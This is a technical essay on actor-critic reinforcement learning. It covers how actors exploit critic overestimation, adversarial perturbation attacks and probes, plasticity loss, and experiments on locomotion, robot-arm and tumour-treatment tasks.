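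Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of an agent acting on its own mistakes. They trained pairs of agents on Atari games. The active agent played to generate data, and the passive agent learned only from that data. Both saw the same batches in the same order but started from different random weights. The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that was enough for its partner. The agents had no separate actor and chose the action they scored highest. After 100 million steps, the two would have chosen different actions in more than 75 percent of states on average, so the passive agent often preferred actions that its partner seldom tried.

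In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values. Ostrovski and colleagues then gave it the active agent's training targets in four of the games. Without its own bootstrapping to amplify the errors, the passive agent stopped overestimating relative to the active agent, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. In another version, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained agent and learned only from data that the frozen original produced. Its performance fell rapidly in most games.

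An agent that collects its own data is partly in the same position when its update ratio is high, because it learns offline between environment steps. If the actor updates as often as the critic, a thousand actor updates come with a thousand new transitions at a ratio of 1, but only 50 at a ratio of 20. The agent can learn more from each correction because it replays each new transition more often, but the actor also moves further between tests of its choices. Voelcker and colleagues found that the effects of severe early overestimation took a long time to fade, even though new data kept arriving.

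### How far can a small critic error move the policy?

Some algorithms limit the search by starting from a policy π_base that imitates the data. They then multiply each action's probability by a factor that grows with its score:

π(a|s) ∝ π_base(a|s) e^{βQ̂(s,a)}

This is called exponential tilting, and β is its strength. At β = 0, the policy only imitates. As β grows, it concentrates on the actions the critic scores highest among those possible under the base policy. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) aim for a policy of this form. They train the imitating policy and the critic separately, and follow the critic's gradient only when the agent chooses an action.

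Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, proved a lemma about such policies. Fix one state and suppose that the learned critic is wrong by at most E at every action. Let one policy tilt π_base by the true values and another tilt it by the learned ones, with the same β. Then

total variation distance ≤ ½(e^{2βE} − 1).

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of actions. It ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no actions in common.

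An error of at most E multiplies each action's tilting factor by a factor between e^{−βE} and e^{βE}. The normalising constant, which makes the probabilities sum to 1, changes by a factor in the same range. Each action's probability therefore changes by a factor between e^{−2βE} and e^{2βE}, and adding up the largest possible differences proves the bound.

Dong and colleagues describe this as exponential amplification of critic errors. But the result is only an upper bound, so it does not show that any critic error produces a distance that large. Above βE ≈ 0.55, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information, because no distance can exceed 1.

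The exact worst case occurs when the critic overrates one group of actions by E and underrates all the others by E. This multiplies the odds of choosing from the overrated group by e^{2βE}. The group's probability rises most, by tanh(βE/2), when it starts at 1/(1 + e^{βE}).

| βE | Upper bound in the lemma | Largest distance that can occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
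| 1 | 3.19 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 26.8 | 0.76 |

At βE = 1, for example, the overrated group's share of the policy's choices can rise from 27 to 73 percent. That is a large shift, but the distance levels off as βE grows, and only the odds grow exponentially. The lemma also limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a second measure of the gap, to 2βE, which grows only in proportion to the error.

The lemma also doesn't account for how the error varies across actions or how much it reduces return. If the critic overestimates the value of every action by E, the extra factor cancels and the two policies are identical. Even a large distance between the policies may not reduce return if they choose between equally good actions.

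Dong and colleagues support their argument with a robot-arm task learned from human demonstrations. Two methods with a fixed tilt strength collapsed during training, when their loss rose above 10²⁰ and their success rate fell from over 80 percent to near zero. A method that continually adjusted how far the policy could move from its pretrained version remained stable. The result supports limiting the search, but it does not test the lemma, because the lemma compares two finished policies and these failures occurred when training diverged.

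### Attacks on a deployed agent

Research on robust reinforcement learning also uses the word "adversarial", usually for an opponent that tries to make a trained agent fail. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies an opponent that alters what the agent observes but not the true state. For instance, a car that receives a slightly wrong position may steer into a wall. To minimise the agent's return, the opponent can choose any observation within a set around the true one.

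Such attacks often use the actor's gradient with the sign reversed. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that passes the critic's gradient back through the actor to the observation, to find the change that leads to the most harmful action. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes one that perturbs the action instead. This attack takes 30 projected gradient steps to find the action with the lowest score within a distance ε of the policy's action, using a critic trained for the attack. The actor's search has no such distance limit. The attack is also designed to lower the return, whereas an actor that exploits its critic lowers the return only as a side effect of trying to raise it.

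Critic errors hinder an attacker who uses the critic to find harmful actions, because an action that the critic underrates may do no harm. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks using the critic from the agent's own training were often weaker than they could be, or impractical, and designed two attacks that do not need it. An agent with a poor critic can therefore look robust to critic-based attacks even though the same critic misled the actor during training.

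## What has been observed in trained agents?

Showing that an actor exploits its critic requires comparing the critic's score for the chosen action with the actual return from that action. It also requires evidence that the actor's search caused the difference, because other learning failures can look much the same.

### Comparing scores with returns

In the 2018 paper that introduced TD3, Fujimoto and colleagues compared a critic's value estimates with the returns its policy earned. They trained DDPG on Hopper and Walker2d, simulated tasks in which a one-legged and a two-legged figure learn to move forward. Over a million training steps, they tracked the critic's average value estimate across 10,000 states. They estimated the true value by starting 1,000 episodes from states in the replay buffer, following the current policy, and averaging the discounted returns. The critic's average was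 clearly higher than the average return on both tasks.

The experiments also compared ways of computing the target value of the actor's action. Using the current actor with the slow target critic helped little, because the actor changes so gradually that the two critics gave nearly the same scores. Training two actors and two critics, and using each critic to score the other actor's action, reduced the overestimation but did not remove it. Taking the lower of two critics' scores reduced it greatly. The improvement from the paired critics fits the argument that the bias comes from using the same score to choose an action and to value it. The improvement from taking the lower score is weaker evidence, because this method would reduce the scores regardless of what had inflated them.

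This measures overestimation directly, but an average doesn't show whether the errors misled the actor, because an equal error at every action would not mislead it. *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (2026) also reports measurements that limit how far the 2018 result extends. On a newer version of Hopper, the critics of SAC, TD3 and TQC (a relative of SAC that discards its highest value estimates) almost never scored the policy's action above the measured return. On a humanoid task, TQC overestimated more often than the paper's new algorithm but still earned a higher return. SAC's critic also counts the bonus for unpredictable actions, which the measured returns leave out, so the comparison is slightly uneven for SAC.

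Some critics may instead underestimate values. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) reports that shrinking the actor network causes this. Its evidence is that, on a common validation dataset, critics trained with small actors gave lower value estimates than critics trained with normal-sized ones. But the small actors also performed worse, and a worse policy has lower true values, so lower estimates alone don't establish underestimation.

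### Error at the current policy's actions

Voelcker and colleagues tested whether the critic is less accurate for actions the current policy would take than for actions in the data. They trained a TD3 agent on dog walk, a simulated task with a complex four-legged body. The agent already had the usual protections of two critics and a network design meant to prevent runaway values.

During training, they held out each new transition with 5 percent probability. At regular intervals, they computed the critic's loss on the training data and on the held-out set. They then reset the simulator to each held-out state, took the current policy's action, and computed the loss on the resulting transition. With one update per environment step, the loss was higher on the held-out data than on the training data, and higher still on the current policy's actions. The held-out transitions and the new ones started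 from the same states, so the additional loss came from the change of action.

The loss compares the critic's estimate with a target that includes another of its estimates, so it can be zero even when both are too high. It also doesn't record the sign of the error, so a large value shows that the critic's estimates are inconsistent with the environment, but not whether they are too high.

The evidence for overestimation comes from a separate comparison of scores and returns at update ratios of 1, 8 and 16. Overestimation grew with the ratio, while returns on the dog tasks stagnated or fell. It was strongest early in training, and this early overestimation appeared across the dog and humanoid tasks.

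Neither result shows that training steered the actor toward the errors. The current policy's action is usually further from the data than the stored action, so the loss would probably be higher there even if the policy had changed at random. A useful control would measure the error at random actions that are as far from the stored actions as the policy's are. Voelcker and colleagues used a perturbation probe and found larger changes in critics trained without model-generated data, which is a different kind of support for the "quasi adversarial" account.

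### Choosing the best of several actions

A robot experiment in *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) examines action selection without training an actor. The researchers used MolmoAct2, a pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of arm movements. They kept the policy fixed and trained a critic on its attempts at each task. Every training target used the next action from the same attempt, so the critic's training involved no maximisation and no actions from a different policy.

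At each decision, the policy proposed N action sequences, and the robot executed the one with the highest critic score. The score was the average of ten networks' outputs minus half their standard deviation, which penalises sequences the networks disagree on. The tasks came from LIBERO-Pro, a simulated benchmark for robot arms.

| Task suite | Success without ranking | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | Predicted advantage, N = 4 to N = 16 |
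|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.224 to 0.446 |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.218 to 0.359 |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.253 to 0.438 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.105 to 0.166 |

The predicted advantage is the best candidate's score minus the average score of all the candidates. Kim and colleagues regard its rise, together with the fall in success, as characteristic of over-optimisation against an imperfect critic. The rise alone is not evidence of error, because the largest of 16 scores tends to exceed their average by more than the largest of 4 does. For independent, normally distributed scores, going from 4 to 16 candidates multiplies the gap by 1.72. The average factor across the four suites is 1.74, so a perfect critic could have produced a similar increase.

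The collapse in success is much stronger evidence. Every candidate came from a policy that succeeds about 75 percent of the time, so a critic that ranked them at random would have left that rate unchanged. This critic must have tended to rank harmful sequences higher. Even a weak tendency could cause the collapse, because its effect compounds over the many decisions in an episode. With 20 decisions, a 13 percent chance of ruining the attempt at each one would reduce the success rate from 75 percent to about 4 percent, the average at N = 4.

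Kim and colleagues checked that the ranking was not accidentally reversed. They attribute the collapse to candidates that the policy rarely produces, because the critic had little data on them and the ones it overestimated were chosen. Two other results fit this explanation. Small corrections along the gradient of the same critic raised average success from 75.0 to about 76 percent. With SmolVLA, a different pretrained policy with its own critics, choosing the highest-ranked candidate changed success by at most 1.4 percentage points on four LIBERO suites. Ranking by a critic is therefore not always harmful, and the damage seems to depend on whether the search reaches candidates that the policy rarely produces.

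The robot's successes are real outcomes, but they don't measure the true value of each selected sequence. The critic's score estimates the value of executing one sequence and then returning to the original policy, whereas the robot ranked candidates at every decision. To test the score, an experimenter would have to execute the selected sequence once, then follow the original policy without ranking.

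### A policy that stopped curing tumours

*Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (Dimitrov and Spigler, 2026) reports an actor losing a good policy during training. The agent treats a simulated tumour, which contains drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells, by choosing a dose between 0 and 1 each day. A cure requires 200 consecutive days with the tumour below 5 percent of its maximum sustainable size and resistant cells in the minority. A hand-built teacher policy gives no drug at first, then gives high doses, then holds the dose at 0.25. An actor trained to imitate this teacher cured all 30 test cases.

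Dimitrov and Spigler then continued the actor's training with SAC. The cure rate fell from 100 percent to zero within 1,000 updates in all 15 runs, which covered five strengths of the bonus for unpredictable actions. It also fell to zero with TD3, which has no such bonus, and with a penalty for departing from the imitated policy. The final policy held the tumour steady without curing it.

To test whether the critic was responsible, its scores for the teacher's dose and the dose the collapsed policy would give were compared at each state of the teacher's successful treatment. The critic scored the collapsed policy's dose higher in 96 percent of states, by 1.26 on average. Across ten other starting conditions, it did so in 94.8 percent of states. The preference was strongest in the maintenance phase, where the exact dose matters most.

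Any well-trained actor should show this pattern, because training moves the actor towards doses with higher critic values. Even a perfect critic might rank the doses this way when the policy is poor. The true value Q^π of the teacher's dose is the return from giving it once and then following the collapsed policy, which never cures. If the maintenance dose helps only when the right doses follow it, its true value may be no higher than the alternative's.

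Dimitrov and Spigler say the ranking is consistent with drift caused by the critic but does not prove it. The repeated collapses suggest such drift, since every version trained the actor on a learned critic and the imitation stage had trained no critic. The actor may simply have followed a critic that had barely begun to learn. A direct test would restart the simulation at each state, give each dose once, follow the collapsed policy to the end, and compare the rewards. Dimitrov and Spigler do not report such returns for either dose.

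### Learning can fail without a maximising actor

Voelcker and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why learning can break down when nothing searches for high scores. They assume a linear critic, Q̂(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ, in which the features φ are fixed and training changes only the weights θ. The buffer contains data from n earlier policies, while the target uses the actions of one fixed policy, Π. Apart from a constant scale, training then moves the weights according to

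dθ/dt = −ΦKΦᵀθ + a constant term, with K = Σ Dᵢ(I − γPΠ).

Here Φ collects the features of all state-action pairs, Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix recording how often policy i visited each pair, P contains the transition probabilities, and I is the identity matrix. K is known as the key matrix. If it is positive definite, meaning that uᵀKu > 0 for every non-zero vector u, the weights do not diverge. Adding and subtracting each old policy's own next actions splits K into two parts:

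K = Σ Dᵢ(I − γPΠᵢ) + γ Σ DᵢP(Πᵢ − Π).

The left-hand sum is the on-policy part, which pairs each policy's data with that policy's own actions. Voelcker and colleagues prove that it is positive definite. In outline, the proof adds each matrix to its transpose. The resulting matrix has off-diagonal entries that are zero or negative and rows with positive sums, so it is diagonally dominant. The right-hand sum is the policy mismatch. It is zero when the old policies and the target policy are the same. Otherwise, it has no guaranteed sign and can outweigh the on-policy part.

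Suppose that in the walking robot example every reward is 0, so every true value is also 0, and the critic has a single weight θ. The features are 1 for the short step from standing, 0 for the shuffle from the crouch, and 2 for the push-off from the crouch. The buffer contains only short steps and shuffles, while the new policy pushes off from the crouch. The critic's score for the short step is θ, but its target is 0.99 × 2θ = 1.98θ, so every update on that step moves θ further from the correct value of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ grows by 9.8 percent per update, from 1 to more than 11,000 after 100 updates. In terms of the split, the on-policy part contributes 1 and the mismatch −1.98, for a total of −0.98.

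The policy in this example never changes, and no step takes a maximum. If θ starts at −1, the scores fall as fast as they would otherwise rise. Real data on the missing action stops the divergence. If a push-off ends the episode, adding one such transition for every four short steps is enough to bring θ back to zero.

An actor would make the divergence one-sided. It would push off while θ is positive and the push-off scores higher than the shuffle, but it would shuffle when θ is negative, which would stop the downward divergence. Mismatch and exploitation can therefore combine, because the actor selects the sign of the error and the mismatch amplifies it.

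The theory gives a sufficient condition for stability, so learning does not necessarily diverge when the key matrix fails it. Features that generalise well from stored actions to new ones can keep learning stable. A neural network's features also change during training, which makes proofs difficult. Voelcker and colleagues' regularised agents did not diverge irrecoverably, although their value estimates for the current policy's actions were still poor.

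A mismatch between the training data and the current policy can also make the critic less accurate without making training unstable. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, uniform sampling weights the loss by how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. Even with enough data, the critic may therefore fit poorly on the pairs the current policy produces.

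### Primacy bias and the loss of plasticity

Other explanations focus on how repeated training affects the networks. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) proposed that agents overfit their first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones. In an extreme demonstration, they let a SAC agent collect 100 transitions on a four-legged running task, then updated it 100,000 times on them. The agent then trained normally but had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

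In a more realistic experiment, Nikishin and colleagues tested whether an agent fails because it collects bad data. An agent that made 9 updates per step performed poorly on the same task. When they gave its replay buffer to a newly initialised copy, the copy's returns rose quickly and approached the best possible performance. The data was good enough, so something about the first agent's networks prevented it from learning.

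The original agent's problem need not have been overfitting. The new copy also started without inflated values, an actor fitted to those values, or the optimiser's accumulated momentum. It had a large buffer from the beginning, whereas the original agent made its early updates on a few transitions. Nikishin and colleagues proposed reinitialising the networks periodically and keeping the buffer. Across a set of control tasks, this raised SAC's score, averaged over the middle half of the runs, from 501 to 656. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because a full reset removes an exploited critic as well as an overfitted one.

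The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a shift in focus from early overfitting to measurable changes in the network. Plasticity, a network's ability to fit new targets, can decline when units stop responding to their inputs (dormant units), weights grow very large, or internal features become nearly redundant (rank collapse).

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, tested whether these symptoms predict failure. As a deliberate stress test, they used very wide critics without normalisation in 612 training runs, and stopped any run whose critic loss or values exploded. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant at 16 updates per step. Yet returns kept rising, the critic's values stayed in the hundreds, and none of these runs exploded.

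At 4 updates per step, 31 of 64 runs exploded on Walker2d and 11 of 32 on Ant, a four-legged task. The growth rate of the critic's values between steps 5,000 and 15,000 predicted which runs would explode, with a score of 0.78 for Walker2d and 0.98 for Ant, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of dormant units predicted explosions no better than chance. The loss of rank after learning began predicted them about as well as value growth did, but the two appeared at about the same time, so Bu and colleagues did not cleanly separate them. Their measure of growth used the absolute value of the critic's outputs, so it doesn't show whether the errors were positive or whether the actor had exploited them.

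Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured plasticity directly at points during training by adding random offsets to a network's outputs, training it towards the altered outputs for a fixed number of steps, and recording what fraction of the error it removed. They tested SAC agents on three tasks with varying amounts of noise and 1, 4 or 8 updates per step. The largest drop in plasticity came early in training. In the hardest noisy settings, agents failed mainly because their values diverged, rather than because plasticity gradually declined. Divergence can also damage plasticity, because it trains the network towards very large targets.

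### When the critic cannot fit its own data

Hussing and colleagues repeated Nikishin and colleagues' extreme test on a simpler task, where a finger spins an object. They trained SAC on 1,000 random transitions for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before normal training. More updates led to larger values and delayed learning for longer, but the agents could still learn afterwards. Some had to unlearn their inflated values first. In others, the values dropped suddenly and the features lost rank, and a few of these agents remained stuck. This may explain the failures that Nikishin and colleagues observed.

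Overfitting is a poor description of this failure. The inflated values appeared at state-action pairs in the training data, where an overfitted critic should be accurate. In ordinary training with 32 updates per step, the critic's loss on its training data also became very large when its values diverged.

Hussing and colleagues suspect that the optimiser's momentum amplifies the divergence. If so, exploitation may explain the initial error but not how large it becomes. Taking the lower of two critics' scores did not prevent the divergence, which suggests that maximisation bias is not its only cause.

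Normalising the critic prevented divergence, but performance still declined slightly as updates per step rose from 8 to 32. Resetting only the actor recovered a meaningful part of the lost performance. In a hopping task, the remaining problem seemed to be underestimation, since using a single critic worked better than taking the lower of two critics' estimates.

### Telling the explanations apart

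The explanations predict different results for experiments that hold one part of the agent fixed. Each prediction follows from one mechanism and assumes the others are absent.

| Test | Exploitation | Policy mismatch alone | Loss of plasticity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare errors at the actor's action and at random actions equally far from the data | more positive at the actor's action | no consistent difference in sign | no consistent difference in sign |
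| Freeze the critic and continue training the actor | overestimation tends to grow | error may change in either direction | no reason for overestimation to grow |
| Freeze the policy and continue training the critic | no new search for errors | values can still diverge | the critic fits new targets slowly |

Each test requires measured returns, because an error shared by the critic's score and its target could leave the critic's loss low. *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* and the 2018 TD3 experiments measured returns at the policy's actions, but neither made the random-action comparison.

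The best-of-N experiment comes closest to isolating selection, because the policy and critic were both fixed when the ranking began. Success fell further as the number of candidates rose, and neither divergence during training nor a declining ability to learn can explain that. However, the experiment leaves out the feedback through the target. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) calls this feedback "iterative error exploitation" and adds that reusing the same data lets the errors persist. It distinguishes this feedback from the shift between the data and the policy, which would still limit accuracy even if every round had fresh data and a new critic.

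Results on the dog and humanoid tasks are evidence against plasticity loss as the main cause. Voelcker and colleagues used model-generated data to correct the critic at the current policy's actions. Periodic resets then barely improved their agents, while BRO, a competing method for high update ratios, still needed resets to perform reliably. If the networks had lost their ability to learn, resets should have helped both methods. Data for random actions did not bring the same improvement, but this does not distinguish mismatch from exploitation, because the current policy's actions matter in both.

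Hussing and colleagues' penalty for departing from the stored actions has the same limitation, because it restricted the actor's search and reduced the policy mismatch at the same time. Either change could account for the smaller divergence.

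## How does an adversarial perturbation measure a critic's smoothness?

To support their account of the actor as an adversary, Voelcker and colleagues ran a search of their own on trained critics. A perturbation probe looks near the actor's chosen action for the action that changes the critic's output most. The probe reading is the size of that change, averaged over states:

reading = average over s of max |Q̂(s,ã) − Q̂(s,π(s))|

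where ã ranges over the legal actions within a distance ρ of π(s). A smooth critic has a low reading.

Zhang and colleagues had already used almost the same quantity as a training penalty in 2020. They needed a critic to guide attacks on a finished agent, and found that a critic guides attacks poorly if its score drops sharply after a slight change of action but the true value does not. So they penalised the largest squared change in the score within 0.05 of each recorded action, on a scale where actions run from 0 to 1. On Hopper, an attack guided by a critic trained without the penalty lowered a standard agent's return from 3,168 to 2,757, while one guided by a critic trained with it lowered the return to 779. The penalty strengthened the attack in most of their comparisons, but on a humanoid task, the attack on the standard agent was stronger without it.

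### The search, step by step

Finding the largest change exactly is impractical for a neural network with many action inputs, so the probe approximates it:

1. Draw a batch of states from the replay buffer. For each state s, compute the actor's action a₀ = π(s) and its score.
2. Pick a random starting action ã within ρ of a₀.
3. Compute the action gradient at ã. Move every component of ã by a small step α, with the sign of the gradient to raise the score or against it to lower the score.
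4. Clip ã. A component more than ρ away from a₀ returns to that distance, and a component outside the legal range returns to its limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, and keep the largest change in score found along the way.
6. Search upward and downward from several random starts, and keep the largest change of all.
7. Average these changes over the batch.

Steps 3 and 4 are the projected gradient steps used in the image attacks. The probe needs a modest amount of compute. With 1,000 states, five starts, two directions and ten steps, it takes 100,000 gradients, about as many as 200 training batches of 512.

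The search visits only legal actions and uses the critic's actual scores, so the largest change it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. The true maximum may be much larger, because gradient steps can stop at a minor peak or trough. Zhang and colleagues point out this weakness in their own gradient searches. For their critic penalty, they instead used convex relaxation, which gives an upper bound on the change by replacing each nonlinear unit of the network with looser limits that are easy to optimise over. Running both methods would give a range that contains the true maximum, though the range might be wide.

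### The probe on the two sine critics

The earlier one-dimensional example has a true value of −a² and a critic

Q̂(a) = −a² + 0.1 sin(ωa).

In this example, ρ = 0.1, the step is 0.02, and the actor chooses the best action under each of two critics, one with ω = 2 and one with ω = 20.

For ω = 20, the best action is 0.075, with a score of 0.094. Suppose the search starts at a random action of 0.10 and looks for a lower score. The slope there is negative, so the search moves right, to 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16. The next step would reach 0.18, but clipping returns it to the edge at 0.175. The score there is −0.065, a change of 0.159. A search for a lower score from 0.05 moves left and ends at −0.025, where the change is 0.143. The reading is the larger of the two changes, about 0.16.

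For ω = 2, the best action is 0.098, and the score changes by about 0.01 at either edge. An exact critic's score would change by almost the same amount around its best action, because −a² falls by 0.01 over a distance of 0.1. The probe's readings for the two critics differ by a factor of 15, although their typical errors are almost equal.

That factor depends on the radius:

| Radius ρ | Exact critic | ω = 2 | ω = 20 |
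|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.159 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.097 | 0.253 |

At a radius of 0.01, the reading reflects only how sharply the critic bends at its peak. At 0.3, the search reaches actions that really are worse, so the reading includes a real drop in value that isn't roughness. The reading for the ω = 20 critic is then only 2.6 times that for the smoother one. The most useful radius is close to the distance from a crest of the error to the next trough, which is 0.157 for ω = 20. Nobody knows that distance in advance for a neural critic, so it makes sense to report readings at several radii.

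### Why start at random and search both ways?

The action gradient is zero at a peak of the critic, so a search that starts there never moves and would give both sine critics a reading of 0. Training seldom leaves an actor exactly on a peak, and signed steps are equally long however gentle the slope, so a search that starts at π(s) may still escape. But the result then depends on tiny differences in the starting point. With ω = 20, a downward search from 0.0750 goes right and finds 0.159, while one from 0.0746 goes left and finds 0.143.

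The problem is worse if the program runs gradient ascent on the squared change, (Q̂(s,ã) − Q̂(s,a₀))². Its gradient contains the factor Q̂(s,ã) − Q̂(s,a₀), which is zero at ã = a₀ whether or not the actor has converged. Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, maximize a squared change of this kind and avoid the problem by starting from a random perturbation. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for the observations that change a policy most. They added random noise to each gradient step, and ten steps were enough to move away from the starting point.

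Although only higher scores attract the actor, an upward-only search mostly measures how far the actor still is from a nearby peak. Its reading shrinks as the actor approaches the peak and is zero at a converged action, where no nearby action scores higher. Suppose the ω = 20 critic stays fixed while the actor moves from 0 to 0.05 and then to 0.075. The upward-only reading falls from 0.094 to 0.012 and then to 0, although the critic is exactly as rough as before. The two-sided reading goes from 0.107 to 0.168 and then to 0.159.

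The same thing can happen at the edge of the legal range. If an actor holds a joint at its upper limit because the critic's slope points outward, the slope is not zero, but any small legal change to that joint lowers the score.

There is a setting in which favouring rises makes sense. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, perturb the state and keep the action from the dataset. For a change of δ in the score, their loss is

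(1 − τ)δ² if the score rises, and τδ² if it falls,

with τ at most 0.5. At 0.5 it treats both directions alike, and at 0 it ignores falls. They give rises more weight because overestimates do more harm in offline learning. No actor has chosen the stored state to maximise the score, so higher scores can exist nearby. An actor has already done that for π(s).

### The remaining settings

The norm defines what "within ρ" means. The steps above use a box, which lets each action component change by up to ρ independently. A ball instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to ρ. For a robot with 12 joint targets and a critic with a slope of 1 along each, a box with ρ = 0.1 lets the critic's value change by up to 12 × 0.1 = 1.2, while a ball of the same radius lets it change by up to √12 × 0.1, or about 0.35. If the critic slopes along only one joint target, both limits are 0.1. Box measurements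 therefore tend to be higher for robots with more joints, which makes them hard to compare across robots. Both norms also require the actions to have a common scale, so that a change of 0.1 means about the same for every component.

The steps should add up to at least 2ρ, the distance from one edge of the box to the opposite edge. Shen and colleagues take ten steps with a step size of 0.2 times the radius, which is just enough if every step has its full length. But their update multiplies the step size by the gradient, so the search moves less where the critic is nearly flat. Large signed steps can instead overshoot a peak. With ω = 20 and a step of 0.02, an upward search from 0.10 ends up alternating between 0.08 and 0.06, on either side of the peak. A program that recorded the absolute change at its last position could report a rise of 0.0045 when the correct answer is zero. Keeping the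 sign of each change until the end prevents this error.

A simple way to check whether an attack uses enough steps is to add more and see whether the result changes. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of steps from 10 to 50 in attacks on their most robust Atari agents, the agents' scores did not fall any further.

Restarting the search from several random points makes it less likely to miss the best endpoint. For ω = 20, half of all random starts lead a downward search to the left edge, where it finds 0.143 instead of 0.159. With one start per state, the average would be 0.151. With five, the chance that all of them go left is about 3 percent. Using a single start loses little here because the search can end in only two places, but a box around 12 joint targets has 4,096 corners, and the score can differ greatly among them.

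When an agent has two critics, we also have to choose which function to measure. Suppose one critic's error is 0.1 sin(20a) and the other's is −0.1 sin(20a). At each critic's own best action, the perturbation lowers that critic's score by 0.16. The errors cancel in the critics' average, which drops by 0.01 at its best action. The lower of the two scores has its best action at 0, where it drops by 0.11. All of these measurements are correct, but the relevant one is of the function that the actor climbs, which is the first critic alone in TD3 and the lower score in SAC.

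The result also depends on which actions and states are probed. Zhang and colleagues centred their penalty on recorded actions, where the critic had training targets. Centring the probe on π(s) tests the critic where the actor uses the critic's slope, often at some distance from the data. Averaging over states can also hide a few extreme cases. If 99 states have a largest change of 0.01 and one has a change of 5, the average is 0.06, which describes none of them. Reporting the median and a high percentile would reveal this spread.

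Finally, the reading has the units of the return. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the reading ten times higher for an equally good critic. Dividing by the critic's average output would correct for that, but adding 50 to every score would then shrink the ratio without changing any slope, so a critic with inflated scores would look smoother than it is. Dividing by the spread of measured returns avoids both problems. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) divides several critic diagnostics, such as prediction error, by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. In the sine example, that gap is 0.90 for the true values of evenly spread actions, so the two readings become 0.18 and 0.012.

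### Readings from humanoid critics

Voelcker and colleagues used the probe on three simulated tasks in which a humanoid learns to stand, walk or run. They compared two versions of their TD3-based agent, both making one update per environment step. One version trained its critic only on real transitions, while the other used the usual mix, in which the model generates 5 percent of the transitions. Both versions trained the model and used the state features it learned, so the comparison isolates the effect of the generated transitions on the critic.

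Readings were higher without the generated transitions. The difference lasted throughout training on the running task and appeared in the middle of training on the standing and walking tasks. Voelcker and colleagues describe the critics with higher readings as having "higher oscillations".

The paper names the method, iterated projected gradient steps, and plots the size of the difference between the critic's scores for π(s) and for the perturbed action. It does not state the norm, the radius, the step size, the number of steps or restarts, or the starting point. It also does not specify whether the search raised the score, lowered it or looked for the largest change in either direction, which of the agent's two critics it used, or whether the plotted values were divided by anything. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for these settings in the public code.

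Among the omitted details, the norm and the number of steps matter less than the search direction and the scale of the values. If both versions faced the same search, a different norm or a few more steps would change the size of the readings but probably not which version had the higher one. The direction could change which is higher, because when the search only looks for higher values, the reading depends on how close each actor is to a peak. The scale could also change it, because the version without generated data had inflated values. A version that earns more also has larger true values, which would raise its reading for a harmless reason.

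A single reading is not enough to justify the word "oscillations". A critic that rises steadily at 1.6 per unit of action, without oscillating, gives a reading of 0.16 at ρ = 0.1, the same as the ω = 20 critic at its peak. To tell them apart, the probe would have to record the scores along its path or at several radii.

The experiment also tests only an update ratio of 1, the mildest setting. Measuring the critic at ratios of 8 and 16 would show whether it gets rougher as its values inflate.

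### Random noise and grids

A cheaper test adds random noise to the action and averages the change in the score. *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation* (2026) analyses this quantity for a noise vector ε:

average of |Q̂(s,a + ε) − Q̂(s,a)| ≈ average of |∇_a Q̂ · ε + ½εᵀHε|

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the action. The first term comes from the slope and the second from the curvature. No search is involved, so starting points, step sizes and restarts no longer matter.

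Averaging over random noise gives a typical change, which can be far below the largest one. For the sine critics with uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, the average change at the best action is 0.058 for ω = 20 and 0.0035 for ω = 2, about a third of the probe readings in both cases. The gap widens with more joints, as it does with more pixels in an image attack. For the critic with a slope of 1 along each of 12 joint targets, the largest change in the box is 1.2 and the average change is about 0.16.

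The average change under noise is more useful for questions about noise, such as how much the critic's score varies under the random perturbations that TD3 adds to its target action. Because an actor moves along the critic's gradient, the largest change is a better guide to what it can encounter as it searches.

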